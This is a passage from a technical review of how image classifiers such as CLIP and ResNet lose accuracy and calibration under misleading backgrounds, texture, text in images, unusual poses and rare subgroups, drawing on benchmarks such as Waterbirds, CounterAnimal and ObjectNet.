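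These limits are too loose to answer the question. For at least some models, though, anyone could count the errors above any confidence threshold directly, because Hekler and colleagues have published their networks' outputs.

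## Misleading backgrounds and textures

Many mistakes on ImageNet-A seem to come from misleading cues outside the object. A small calculation shows that these cues affect confidence differently from blur or noise.

### Why a spurious cue can make a model confident

Suppose a classifier with two labels, "cow" and "seal", receives a photograph of a cow on a beach. The animal's shape favours "cow" by 3 to 1. The beach favours "seal" by 20 to 1, because the training photographs show far more seals than cows on beaches. If the two cues are independent within each class and the classes are equally common, the right way to combine them is to multiply the odds:

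$$\frac{P(\text{seal})}{P(\text{cow})} = \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{20}{1} \approx 6.7$$

The classifier answers "seal" with a confidence of 6.7/7.7, or 0.87.

Blur weakens all the evidence at once. In the table, a blur reduces the odds from each cue to their square root.

| Photograph | Odds from shape | Odds from background | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in a field | 3 to 1 for cow | 20 to 1 for cow | cow | 0.98 |
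| Cow in a field, blurred | 1.7 to 1 for cow | 4.5 to 1 for cow | cow | 0.89 |
| Cow on a beach | 3 to 1 for cow | 20 to 1 for seal | seal | 0.87 |
| Cow on a beach, blurred | 1.7 to 1 for cow | 4.5 to 1 for seal | seal | 0.72 |
| Cow on a beach, too small to make out | even | 20 to 1 for seal | seal | 0.95 |

More blur would move the classifier's confidence for the cow in the field further towards 0.5, which correctly reflects that it is guessing. The classifier is confidently wrong about the cow on the beach even though the photograph is sharp. Real blur may also weaken some cues more than others. It can hide the outline of a distant animal while leaving sand and sea easy to recognise, which raises confidence in the wrong label, as in the last row.

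The classifier's 0.87 confidence in "seal" is accurate on photographs like the training ones, where about 87 of every 100 pictures with this evidence show seals. If the background is unrelated to the label in a new collection, shape is the only real evidence, and 75 of 100 such pictures show cows. The classifier still labels all 100 as seals with a confidence of 0.87 but is right on only 25, so it is overconfident by 62 points.

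A test set of only cows on beaches would show a gap of 87 points. Part of that gap is a selection effect like the one in ImageNet-A, because the set excludes animals such as seals, for which a beach background favors the correct label.

Nothing forces a neural network to multiply odds, but CLIP may come close. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, pasted objects onto unrelated backgrounds to make 300,000 scenes. They compared each scene's vector with the sum of the vectors for the object alone and the background alone. With encoders of the same size, the cosine similarity averaged 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, against 0.72 to 0.75 for networks trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2, which learned without labels. (These values need a baseline. If any two CLIP images had a similarity of 0.5, an unrelated picture would already score 0.58.)

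If a scene's vector is such a sum, each caption's score is the sum of an object part and a background part. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so the odds from the two parts multiply, as in the cow example. But CLIP first rescales the image vector to length 1. For an object and a background with a similarity of 0.5, the sum has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73, so the rescaling acts like a temperature of 1.73. It would reduce the confidence in "seal" from 0.87 to 0.75, but the model would still choose the wrong animal. Zaazou and Thomas measured the geometry and, in later experiments, accuracy, but not confidence.

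### Texture against shape

The best-known test of conflicting cues comes from Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to make images such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Each image had one correct answer by shape and another by texture, out of 16 broad categories. Shape bias, the percentage of shape answers among all shape and texture answers, was about 96% for people and 22% for a ResNet-50.

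In the paper's opening example, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 0.81 for a patch of elephant skin and 0.64 for a cat covered in the same texture. The cat's shape lowered the network's confidence by 17 percentage points, but none of its top three labels was a kind of cat. This is a single image, and the main experiments counted only the top label, not its probability.

Tu and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers on the same kind of image and found that CLIP relied more on shape. Fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced this preference. Higher input resolution also reduced it, perhaps because finer detail makes texture easier to detect. Model size did not explain the differences.

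A high shape bias does not mean that a model's confidence estimates are good. The measure ignores every image on which the model's answer matches neither the shape nor the texture. A model that gives 30 shape answers, 10 texture answers and 60 others on 100 images has a shape bias of 75% but an accuracy, judged by shape, of only 30%. The measure also ignores confidence, so a texture answer at 0.4 counts the same as one at 0.95. Finally, shape bias compares only the object's shape and surface texture, so a model with a high shape bias can still depend heavily on the background.

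### Which part of the picture a model uses

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) tested how much image models depend on the background. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they took the five internal features of a ResNet-50 that contributed most to its predictions. Online workers judged whether each feature showed part of the object or something that only accompanied it (a spurious feature). The workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, including all five in 15 classes. Singla and colleagues then used the object features to mark out the object in each test image, and added random noise either to that region or to everything around it.

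The study measured the accuracy of 42 models. The last column of the table shows the accuracy lost to noise on the object divided by the accuracy lost to noise on the surroundings. A low ratio means the model's accuracy depends more on the surroundings.

| Model | Accuracy, no noise (%) | Noise on surroundings (%) | Noise on object (%) | Ratio of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2 | 84.5 | 57.6 | 4.5 |
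| ViT-B/16 | 88.7 | 83.5 | 71.5 | 3.3 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 95.8 | 94.6 | 91.6 | 3.7 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 68.7 | 55.9 | 31.2 | 2.9 |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 58.9 | 2.4 |

Singla and colleagues instead divided the gap between the two accuracies under noise by the largest gap possible for a model with the same average. The zero-shot CLIP transformers depended most on the surroundings by both this measure and the simple ratio.

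Their broader conclusion, that transformers depend more on spurious cues than convolutional networks do, seems less secure. DeiT scores poorly on their measure, but noise of this strength hardly affects it anywhere, and its ratio is not far from the ResNet-50's. Another transformer, Swin-S, has a ratio above 9.

Noise on the object removes evidence without adding any for another label, so this experiment can't show how a model responds to a background that contradicts the object. A second analysis in the same paper comes closer to showing this. For 324 classes with both spurious and object features, Singla and colleagues compared the images that one ResNet-50 wrongly assigned to a class with those it assigned correctly. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker object features. The network labelled one fireboat an airship, apparently because of what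 looked like a cloudy sky.

In 17 classes, the accompanying features instead tended to favour the right label. For example, the network recognised a matchstick from its flame when most of the stick was outside the frame. These results measure the strength of internal features, not probabilities, but they show surroundings pushing a network towards a wrong label.

### The same birds on water and on land

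Waterbirds is a test set of cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land, which a model must classify as waterbirds or landbirds. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues tested a CLIP model that they had trained themselves, but not on Waterbirds, in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022). They also tested CLIPpy, a variant that starts from differently pretrained encoders and replaces CLIP's single summary vector with the strongest response across positions in the image.

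| Accuracy (%) | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, CLIP | 80.2 | 48.1 |
| Landbirds, CLIP | 38.8 | 71.7 |
| Waterbirds, CLIPpy | 76.9 | 74.9 |
| Landbirds, CLIPpy | 80.0 | 84.1 |

CLIP scored 32 or 33 points lower when the background was wrong, and CLIPpy only 2 to 4 points lower. Since the birds are cut-outs, their own appearance probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

Other CLIP models have done much better on Waterbirds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 83.6% for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on its worst combination of bird and background, and 72.9% for the older CLIP ResNet-50. Zaazou and Thomas report 51.3% for a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION and 50.9% for SigLIP 2.

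The captions may account for some of this. A caption with the word "waterbird" partly matches a picture of a sparrow over a lake, because the word refers to the misleading background as well as the bird. Rubinstein and colleagues instead compared each image with the names of individual bird species and then grouped the species into the two classes.

Rubinstein and colleagues also replaced everything outside the bird's true outline with grey and cropped the image. This raised the ViT-L/14's accuracy on its worst combination from 83.6% to 96.7%, so most of its errors there depended on the background.

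None of these experiments measured confidence, but some accuracies are low enough to imply overconfidence. A model choosing between two labels assigns its predicted label a probability of at least 0.5. If its accuracy $a$ on some group of images is below 0.5, its average confidence on that group must exceed its accuracy by at least $0.5 - a$.

Zaazou and Thomas trained a last layer on frozen encoders, using a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the expected background. On the worst combination of bird and background, accuracy was 24.5% for CLIP and 21.9% for SigLIP 2, so the classifiers were overconfident by at least 25 and 28 points. In a second task, the classifier had to predict a person's gender after training only on images of women in kitchens and men on construction sites. CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of person and setting was 5.3%, so it was overconfident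 by at least 44 points. These figures assume a mean confidence of 0.5, the lowest possible with two classes, and the true gaps are larger wherever mean confidence was higher.

The bound doesn't help with the results of Ranasinghe and colleagues. Their model chose among three labels, so its confidence could have been as low as one third, below its lowest accuracy.

Zaazou and Thomas also found that the damage is reversible. They first trained the encoder to give an object the same vector on many random backgrounds, then fitted the last layer to the same one-sided training images. CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose to 91.8%.

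### CounterAnimal and the dispute over its gap

Because birds pasted onto backgrounds look artificial, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used real photographs from iNaturalist to build CounterAnimal, a dataset of 45 ImageNet animal classes, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. Each class has one group of photographs with a common background, such as polar bears on snow, and another with an uncommon one, such as polar bears on dirt.

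CLIP models with different designs and training data were all less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, while networks trained on ImageNet were affected less. Larger models and better training data reduced the problem for CLIP but did not remove it. Rubinstein and colleagues measured an accuracy gap of 15.0 points for one ViT-L/14, about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, and about 6 points for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B. DataComp and DFN-5B are filtered collections of web images. All these results measure accuracy, so they don't show how confident the models were in their errors.

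*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) reports that CounterAnimal was split into easier and harder groups based on CLIP's own accuracy. As with ImageNet-A, that selection tends to make the gap between the groups larger for CLIP than for models with different weaknesses, which complicates the comparison with the ImageNet networks.

Rubinstein and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that removing the background should close the gap if the background causes it. They used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each picture, then greyed out everything else and cropped the picture. The gap shrank from 15.0 points to 8.5. For the DataComp and DFN-5B models the gap hardly changed, and for no CLIP model did it fall below 5 points. They conclude that the photographs with uncommon backgrounds are probably harder for other reasons as well.

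Their paper also cites a gap that fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This is weaker evidence because it comes from AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that still receives the background, with the outline as an extra input.

An animal's appearance can vary with its setting, which would explain part of the remaining gap. The ptarmigan, one of the birds in CounterAnimal, is white in winter and brown in summer, so erasing the snow from a winter picture still leaves a bird that looks different from one in a summer picture.

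Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They hid one region of each image at a time from a CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured how much the image's match with the predicted label fell. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential regions lay mostly outside the animal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easier group and 46.6% of the harder one, but background-driven errors made up a similar share of the errors in each group (6.2% and 7.3%). In most of the other errors, the model mistook one animal for a similar one, such as a jaguar for a cheetah.

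Those percentages are shares of the errors. Background-driven errors occurred on 2.0% of all images in the easier group and 3.4% in the harder one, which accounts for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate.

This method probably undercounts errors caused by the background. A jaguar and a cheetah are so similar in shape that even a slight influence from the background can decide which one the model picks. Most of the match with "cheetah" would still come from the animal, so Agarwal and colleagues would count the error as a confusion between similar animals. Removing the background probably overstates its effect, because the crop also enlarges the animal. Together, the two analyses suggest that the background accounts for somewhere between a tenth and a little under half of CLIP's gap on CounterAnimal, although they used different CLIP models.

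### Changing only the background

A fairer test keeps the object and changes its surroundings. To build a dataset called COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 ImageNet images from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach and a kitchen. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 24 points less accurate on the edited images than on the originals. The drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Editing may have damaged some of the objects, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole drop.

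Background-driven errors made up 15.6% of all errors, more than twice the share on CounterAnimal. When Agarwal and colleagues also changed the object's scale, their share rose to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. One would expect this from the cow example, because when the cow is too small to make out, the beach is the only evidence left.

The results for 18 models can also be used to separate the effects of model size and training data. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

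| Model | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Background-driven share of errors (%) | Background-driven errors, share of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 56.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 59.7 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B | 59.1 | 15.7 | 6.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 62.2 | 15.7 | 5.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 60.2 | 16.4 | 6.5 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 61.6 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
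| SigLIP 2, SO/14 | WebLI | 63.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |

For models trained on LAION data, scaling from ViT-L to the much larger ViT-bigG did not change the rate of background-driven errors, while better-filtered data lowered it slightly. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the benefit of curated data, but the differences are small, and a smaller model trained on DataComp had the highest share of background-driven errors of all 18 models when the scale of the objects changed.

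SigLIP 2 is the most accurate model in this table and also makes the most background-driven errors. Zaazou and Thomas found that its vectors were the closest to a plain sum of object and background. The two findings are consistent, but the link is tentative because a base-sized SigLIP 2 made such errors at a rate of only 7.1%.

COVAR measures accuracy and the source of errors, but its published shares of background-driven errors don't separate errors made with 0.3 confidence from those made with 0.9.

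### Words in captions and in pictures

Text can also mislead CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) tested CLIP on a photograph of an apple, and it gave "Granny Smith" a probability of 0.856 and "iPod" 0.004. With a handwritten paper label reading "iPod" stuck to the apple, which was still in plain view, "iPod" rose to 0.997 and "Granny Smith" fell to 0.001. The label changed the odds between the two by a factor of more than 100,000, far more than the beach did in the cow example. This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it is a direct measurement of a confident error caused by a spurious cue.

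Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched for such cues systematically. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites CLIP's image vector as a combination of a few components chosen from 30,000. Many of the components correspond to something recognisable. For each ImageNet class, they measured each component's mean contribution to the match between the class name and pictures of that class. Then they looked for pictures of other things that matched the name almost as well, and flagged any component whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above that mean.

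After checking the flagged components by hand, they had 232 failure cases for a CLIP ViT-B/16:

| Cause | Cases | Change in AUROC with fuller captions |
|---|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
| Ambiguous words, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Spurious visual cues | 57 | −0.005 |
| Text in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |

Two thirds of the cases thus come from the wording of the label rather than the picture. The last column shows how much better CLIP separated true class members from the misleading pictures when Dreyer and colleagues used the full class description in several caption templates. Fuller captions helped with ambiguous words and with text in the picture, but the change for spurious visual cues was well within the margin of error.

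Dreyer and colleagues call the misleading pictures "high-confidence" samples because they have a high similarity to one caption. Confidence as a probability also depends on the competing captions. ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane. If both have the caption "crane", their scores are identical and neither can have a probability above 0.5. But a picture that matches "Egyptian cat" because it shows something else Egyptian could get a high probability if no other caption fits it better. The AUROC values measure how well the similarity to one caption ranks pictures, so they don't show how many of the 232 cases are confident errors.

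The same study found that CLIP was less prone to being misled by spurious visual cues when it matched images to captions than were classifiers trained on its image vectors. Captions specify in advance what to match, whereas a trained classifier can use any feature that happens to correlate with a label in its training set.

Dreyer and colleagues trained one such classifier to recognise melanoma, using a version of CLIP made for skin images, and found that a red tint made it less likely to predict melanoma. Artificially reddening the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. If the tint had only hidden detail, both figures would probably have fallen. A test using only non-melanoma images would have made the classifier appear to improve.

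## Unusual viewpoints and ObjectNet

A camera angle that is rare in training photographs can mislead a classifier even when the background does not. Such angles are rare because people tend to photograph things upright and from the side. Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026), in *Every9D-22M*, plotted the camera directions in two older collections of annotated photographs, ImageNet3D and Pascal3D+. Most lay in a narrow band around the object's equator, and few were from above or below.

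### Photographs taken to order

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built the ObjectNet test set by paying people to photograph household objects in their own homes, in poses assigned at random. Instructions on the workers' phones specified which object to find, which of four rooms to put it in, how to turn it, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at 45 degrees. The required pose appeared on screen as a box with labelled faces. Workers saw almost no example pictures of the objects, so that they would not look for objects that resembled them. They matched the assigned rotation, one of 50, to within about 20 degrees.

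Nearly 6,000 workers took 95,824 pictures, of which Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures showed an image of the object on a screen, or came from workplaces where many people would have used the same background. ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. Its licence forbids training on the images.

### Selection by pose and selection by failure

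No model's answers decided which photographs went into ObjectNet, so it avoids the selection effect that makes even a calibrated model look overconfident on a filtered set. (There is one small exception. Barbu and colleagues removed the pictures of screens partly because models find them very easy.)

ObjectNet is still far from a representative sample of ordinary photographs. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.80 on every image and is right on 82% of upright objects and 42% of tilted ones. If 5% of ordinary photographs show tilted objects and the rest show upright ones, the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs is 80%, so it is calibrated. On a set of only tilted objects, the same model is overconfident by 38 percentage points.

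This model could have avoided that gap by lowering its confidence on tilted objects, since the tilt is visible in the photograph. With a confidence of 0.82 on upright objects and 0.42 on tilted ones, it would be calibrated on any mixture of the two. No model can avoid a gap this way on a set made up of its own errors, where its accuracy is zero by construction. A gap on ObjectNet is therefore better evidence of real overconfidence than a gap of the same size on ImageNet-A.

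### The original drop in accuracy

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All six were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 labelled 29% of the ObjectNet images correctly. Seven people scored about 95% when asked which objects were in each scene, though that is easier than giving the single correct label.

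Limited retraining on ObjectNet images did not close the gap. Barbu and colleagues made an exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained ResNet-152's last layer on eight images per class, which raised accuracy to 39%. With 64 images per class, it reached 50%. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 percentage points.

Ali Borji objected that ImageNet photographs usually show one object, whereas a picture taken in someone's kitchen shows many. If a network labels the table instead of the mug on it, the answer is wrong by ObjectNet's label, but the mug's angle did not cause the error. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full images with the same code, and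 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. Borji's full-image scores were lower than theirs, possibly because the code did not average over several altered copies of each image. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70% when the networks saw only the boxes.

Borji estimated that even if the larger gain applied to the best published results, a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain. Borji (2021) also concluded, in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, that ObjectNet is still hard after cropping. Cropping enlarges the object and removes other objects and most of the background, but it does not turn the object the right way up. The remaining gap therefore includes any effect of rotation and viewpoint, along with the effects of poor light, hands covering the object, odd examples such as an unusual helmet, and some wrong labels.

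Other objects in an ObjectNet image can distort counts of confident errors as well as accuracy. If a model answers "table" with a confidence of 0.95, and the picture contains a table that isn't the target object, a count on the full images treats that answer as a confident error. Anyone counting confident errors on ObjectNet should use images cropped to the target object or check what else is in the picture.

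### How much of the drop comes from pose

Barbu and colleagues also found that ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for the room, 20 for the object's rotation and 15 for the camera's viewpoint. They concluded that these three controls explain much of the drop.

The gaps are probably inflated. For each class, Barbu and colleagues ranked the rooms from most to least accurate, then averaged the ranked results over classes. If they used the same photographs for both steps, a gap would appear even if the room made no difference, because accuracy would still vary between rooms by chance. A class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. At an accuracy of 29%, chance alone would separate the best of four rooms from the worst by about 15 points, and the best of three viewpoints from the worst by about 10. These values are slightly lower if some classes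 are much easier than others. The effect of the room could therefore be close to zero, and the effect of viewpoint perhaps a third of its published size. The rotation figure can't be checked in the same way without knowing how the 50 rotations were grouped.

### Turning one object at a time

Computer graphics can isolate the effect of rotation because a program can turn an object while keeping the background the same. Abbas and Deny (2022) did this in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* with 17 detailed 3D models, including a forklift, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They chose objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when they were within 10 degrees of upright. They then rotated each object around a single axis and tested 38 networks on 27,540 images.

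Every network lost accuracy, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and by 29.5 on average. Accuracy was lowest when an object was turned 90 degrees out of the plane of the image, for example when a vehicle pointed at the camera or away from the ground. Rotation within the plane of the image, like tilting the camera, lowered accuracy slightly less for most networks.

Training on very large datasets helped more than any choice of architecture. A Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2 pretrained on 300 million images lost the least accuracy, although a much smaller EfficientNet trained the same way did no better than many networks trained on less data. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs but not fine-tuned on ImageNet, did not show the same benefit. Captions suggesting an unusual pose improved its accuracy slightly.

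The best networks still made errors that a person would probably avoid, such as labelling a tank a shield or a cannon a harp. Rotation may therefore act like blur when it hides the parts that identify an object, and confidence should then fall. When the visible parts resemble something else, rotation may act more like a misleading background, and confidence can stay high.

When Abbas and Deny also changed each object's size while rotating it around all three axes, the networks were 24.5 to 78.2 percentage points less accurate than on ordinary views. For most networks, accuracy under both changes was close to accuracy under rotation alone multiplied by accuracy under scaling alone. By that rule, a network that is right 80% of the time under each change alone would be right 64% of the time under both. To stay calibrated, its confidence would have to fall as much as its accuracy.

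Accuracy fell less on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on frames from videos in which people walked around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNet-V2 photographs of the same ten categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets were almost equally accurate on both. People filming an object rarely go underneath it or turn it over, so these videos contain fewer extreme views than the rendered images.

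### Recognising an object from one view in twelve

*Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) repeated the rotation test with far more objects. About 47,000 3D models from 1,156 categories were each rendered from 12 random directions on a plain background. Zero-shot CLIP models then chose among the category names. The table gives their accuracy on a random view and the share of objects they labelled correctly from at least one of the 12 views. The last column divides the first figure by the second to show how often a model was right about the objects it recognised at least once.

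| CLIP model | Training data | Random view (%) | At least one of 12 views (%) | Views right, among objects recognised at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 21.4 | 43.9 | 49 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 29.1 | 52.3 | 56 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 24.1 | 46.9 | 51 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 30.6 | 50.5 | 61 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 27.0 | 50.3 | 54 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 32.9 | 52.1 | 63 |
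| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 32.3 | 50.1 | 64 |

Deitke and colleagues interpret the gap of 18 to 23 points between the two accuracies as a sign that the models are strongly overfitted to standard views. Part of the gap would appear even if the models had no preference for standard views. A model whose answer switches between "mug" and "cup" has 12 chances to give the right one, and the view on which it succeeds need not be a standard one.

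The table also shows that recognition depends heavily on the object. If OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had an independent 29.1% chance of being right on each view, it would recognise 98% of objects at least once. It recognised only 52.3%. It failed on the rest from every view, so viewpoint can't be the main reason for those failures. Many of the 3D models are cartoons or abstract designs, and some of the categories are hard to tell apart.

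Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the largest recognised about as many objects as the smallest but recognised them from more viewpoints. Larger models in this group seem to be more consistent across viewpoints without recognising more objects.

### People and models on the same poses

People easily recognize objects in unusual poses when they have time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed rendered images of 51 objects, upright and rotated, to 24 people and 12 models. For each image, the person or model chose between the correct label and one incorrect label.

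| Viewer | Upright (%) | Rotated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

The five vision networks included ConvNeXt, BEiT and a vision transformer, all large and fine-tuned on ImageNet. They were right on 91% to 100% of images when the objects were turned by only 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures was not the main cause of their errors.

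An EfficientNet had mislabelled about half of the rotated images, and for those images its label was used as the wrong option. This form of adversarial filtering lowered the networks' scores. The five networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated images that the EfficientNet got right and 54.2% on those it got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. Ollikka and colleagues put the EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighted by that rate, the networks' average is about 76%, still more than 20 points below their score on upright objects.

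Gemini 1.5 Flash almost matched people, and it lost only 4.7 points between the two groups of rotated images. Multimodal chat models receive the two options together with the picture and can reconsider the picture with those options in mind, which the vision networks cannot do. Ollikka and colleagues suggest this as one explanation and different training data as another. The chat models tested are now more than two years old, so the low scores of some of them are weak evidence about current ones. The test recorded only which option each model chose, not how confident it was.

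### Pose in ordinary photographs

CLIP handles many kinds of variation better than classifiers trained on ImageNet, but pose is an exception. Tu and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation photographs for factors such as pose, lighting and partial views. For each factor, they compared a model's accuracy on the photographs labeled with that factor with the accuracy expected from its overall performance.

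By this measure, CLIP models were more robust than other models on six of the ten main factors: subcategory, colour, shape, texture, and objects that were smaller or larger than usual. They were less robust on pose and partial view, and about the same on background. On pose, models trained on OpenAI's collection did better than those trained on LAION. Fine-tuning on ImageNet improved accuracy on partial views. Tu and colleagues found the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses in their extended 2024 study.

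The pose label covers 16,080 of the 48,868 photographs, about a third, so most of these poses can't be very unusual. CLIP's weakness is therefore with moderate variation, which also appears in the training data of ImageNet classifiers. Some of the other comparisons use few images. Only 157 photographs have the "larger" label, so a single model's accuracy on them has a standard error of three or four points.

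### ObjectNet scores of newer encoders

The networks of 2019 are a poor guide to current accuracy on ObjectNet. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) reports scores for three encoders after further training with several methods. The best version of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L scored 88.1 on ObjectNet and 94.6 on ImageNet. The corresponding scores were 91.3 and 95.8 for MetaCLIP, a CLIP model trained on a different web collection, and 88.0 and 96.7 for SigLIP. These ImageNet scores are well above the usual accuracy of similar zero-shot models, so the measure may be more lenient than counting only how often the top-ranked label is correct. The gap of 4.5 to 8.7 points between the two test sets therefore can't be compared directly with the 2019 gap of 40 to 45 points.

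The choice of classes also matters. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduced Meta's encoder of that name, notes that robustness tests on ObjectNet normally use only some of the dataset's 313 classes, and it adds a test on all of them.

### Whether confidence falls with the viewpoint

Tu and colleagues used ObjectNet as one of the shifted datasets in their study, which found that zero-shot CLIP is comparatively well calibrated after temperature scaling, but their plots combine results for every rotation, room and viewpoint.

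*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2023) measured expected calibration error (ECE) on ObjectNet for a CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot and after fine-tuning with several methods. Its own method, CaRot, had an average ECE 0.0123 lower than the best earlier method and was 1.51 points more accurate on average. Those averages cover ObjectNet and four other datasets, including ImageNet-A and a set of sketches, so they don't isolate the effect of viewpoint.

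An older experiment did record confidence across poses. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light, at random angles and positions. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained only on ImageNet. On ordinary views of these objects, its accuracy was 83% and its mean confidence was 0.78, so it was slightly underconfident. On random poses, its accuracy on the typical object was only about 3%. Its median confidence was 0.41 when it was right and 0.21 when it was wrong.

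Accuracy fell further than confidence on random poses. If we take 0.21 as the typical confidence on these poses, the network's confidence fell by about 57 points and its accuracy by about 80, a shift of about 23 points towards overconfidence. This figure is rough because it compares a mean with a median.

Some errors remained very confident. In one example, the network recognised a fire truck in its usual pose with a confidence of 0.99 but labelled another view of it "fireboat" with 0.98. Errors with a confidence of at least 0.7 involved 797 different wrong labels. They occurred about equally often at every angle and distance, so a user could not have told from any one angle that a confident error was likely.

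In this experiment, Alcorn and colleagues varied the objects' distance from the camera as well as their rotation, and many objects were very small in the picture. Most of the objects the network classified correctly were close to the camera. Small size probably accounts for part of the drop in both accuracy and confidence, which would explain why accuracy fell so much further than in Abbas and Deny's test, where object size was fixed.

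The studies by Barbu, Abbas, Deitke, Ollikka, Tu and their respective colleagues report accuracy for different poses, or calibration over all poses together, but not how a large pretrained model's confidence changes as an object turns. The data needed to measure this already exist. ObjectNet records the assigned rotation and viewpoint of every photograph, and Sommer and colleagues' 2026 collection gives the camera's direction for 22.8 million real images, taken from angles spread almost evenly around the objects. Grouping a model's predictions by angle, with objects cropped to a similar size, would show whether its confidence falls as fast as its accuracy.

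## Rare and unseen kinds within a known category

A sharp, upright photograph without misleading surroundings can still show a kind of object that was rare in or absent from the classifier's training data, such as a particular species of bird. Standard calibration tests easily miss errors on these objects because most test sets contain few examples of them.

### How an average hides a failing group

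Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 on every image. Common kinds of object make up 95% of the test set, and the model labels 92.1% of them correctly. The other 5% are rare kinds, and it labels half of them correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.921 + 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.90. All the predictions fall into one bin, in which confidence equals accuracy, so average overconfidence and expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero, even though the model is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the rare kinds.

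With a weight of 5%, those 40 points shrink to 2, and slight underconfidence on the common images cancels them. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) avoids this dilution by using MaxECE, the highest calibration error in any group, whatever the group's size. *Plex* (2022), a study of large pretrained models, gives a starker example from text. If about 10% of comments are toxic, a model that always answers "not toxic" can have high accuracy and a low ECE without identifying any toxic comments.

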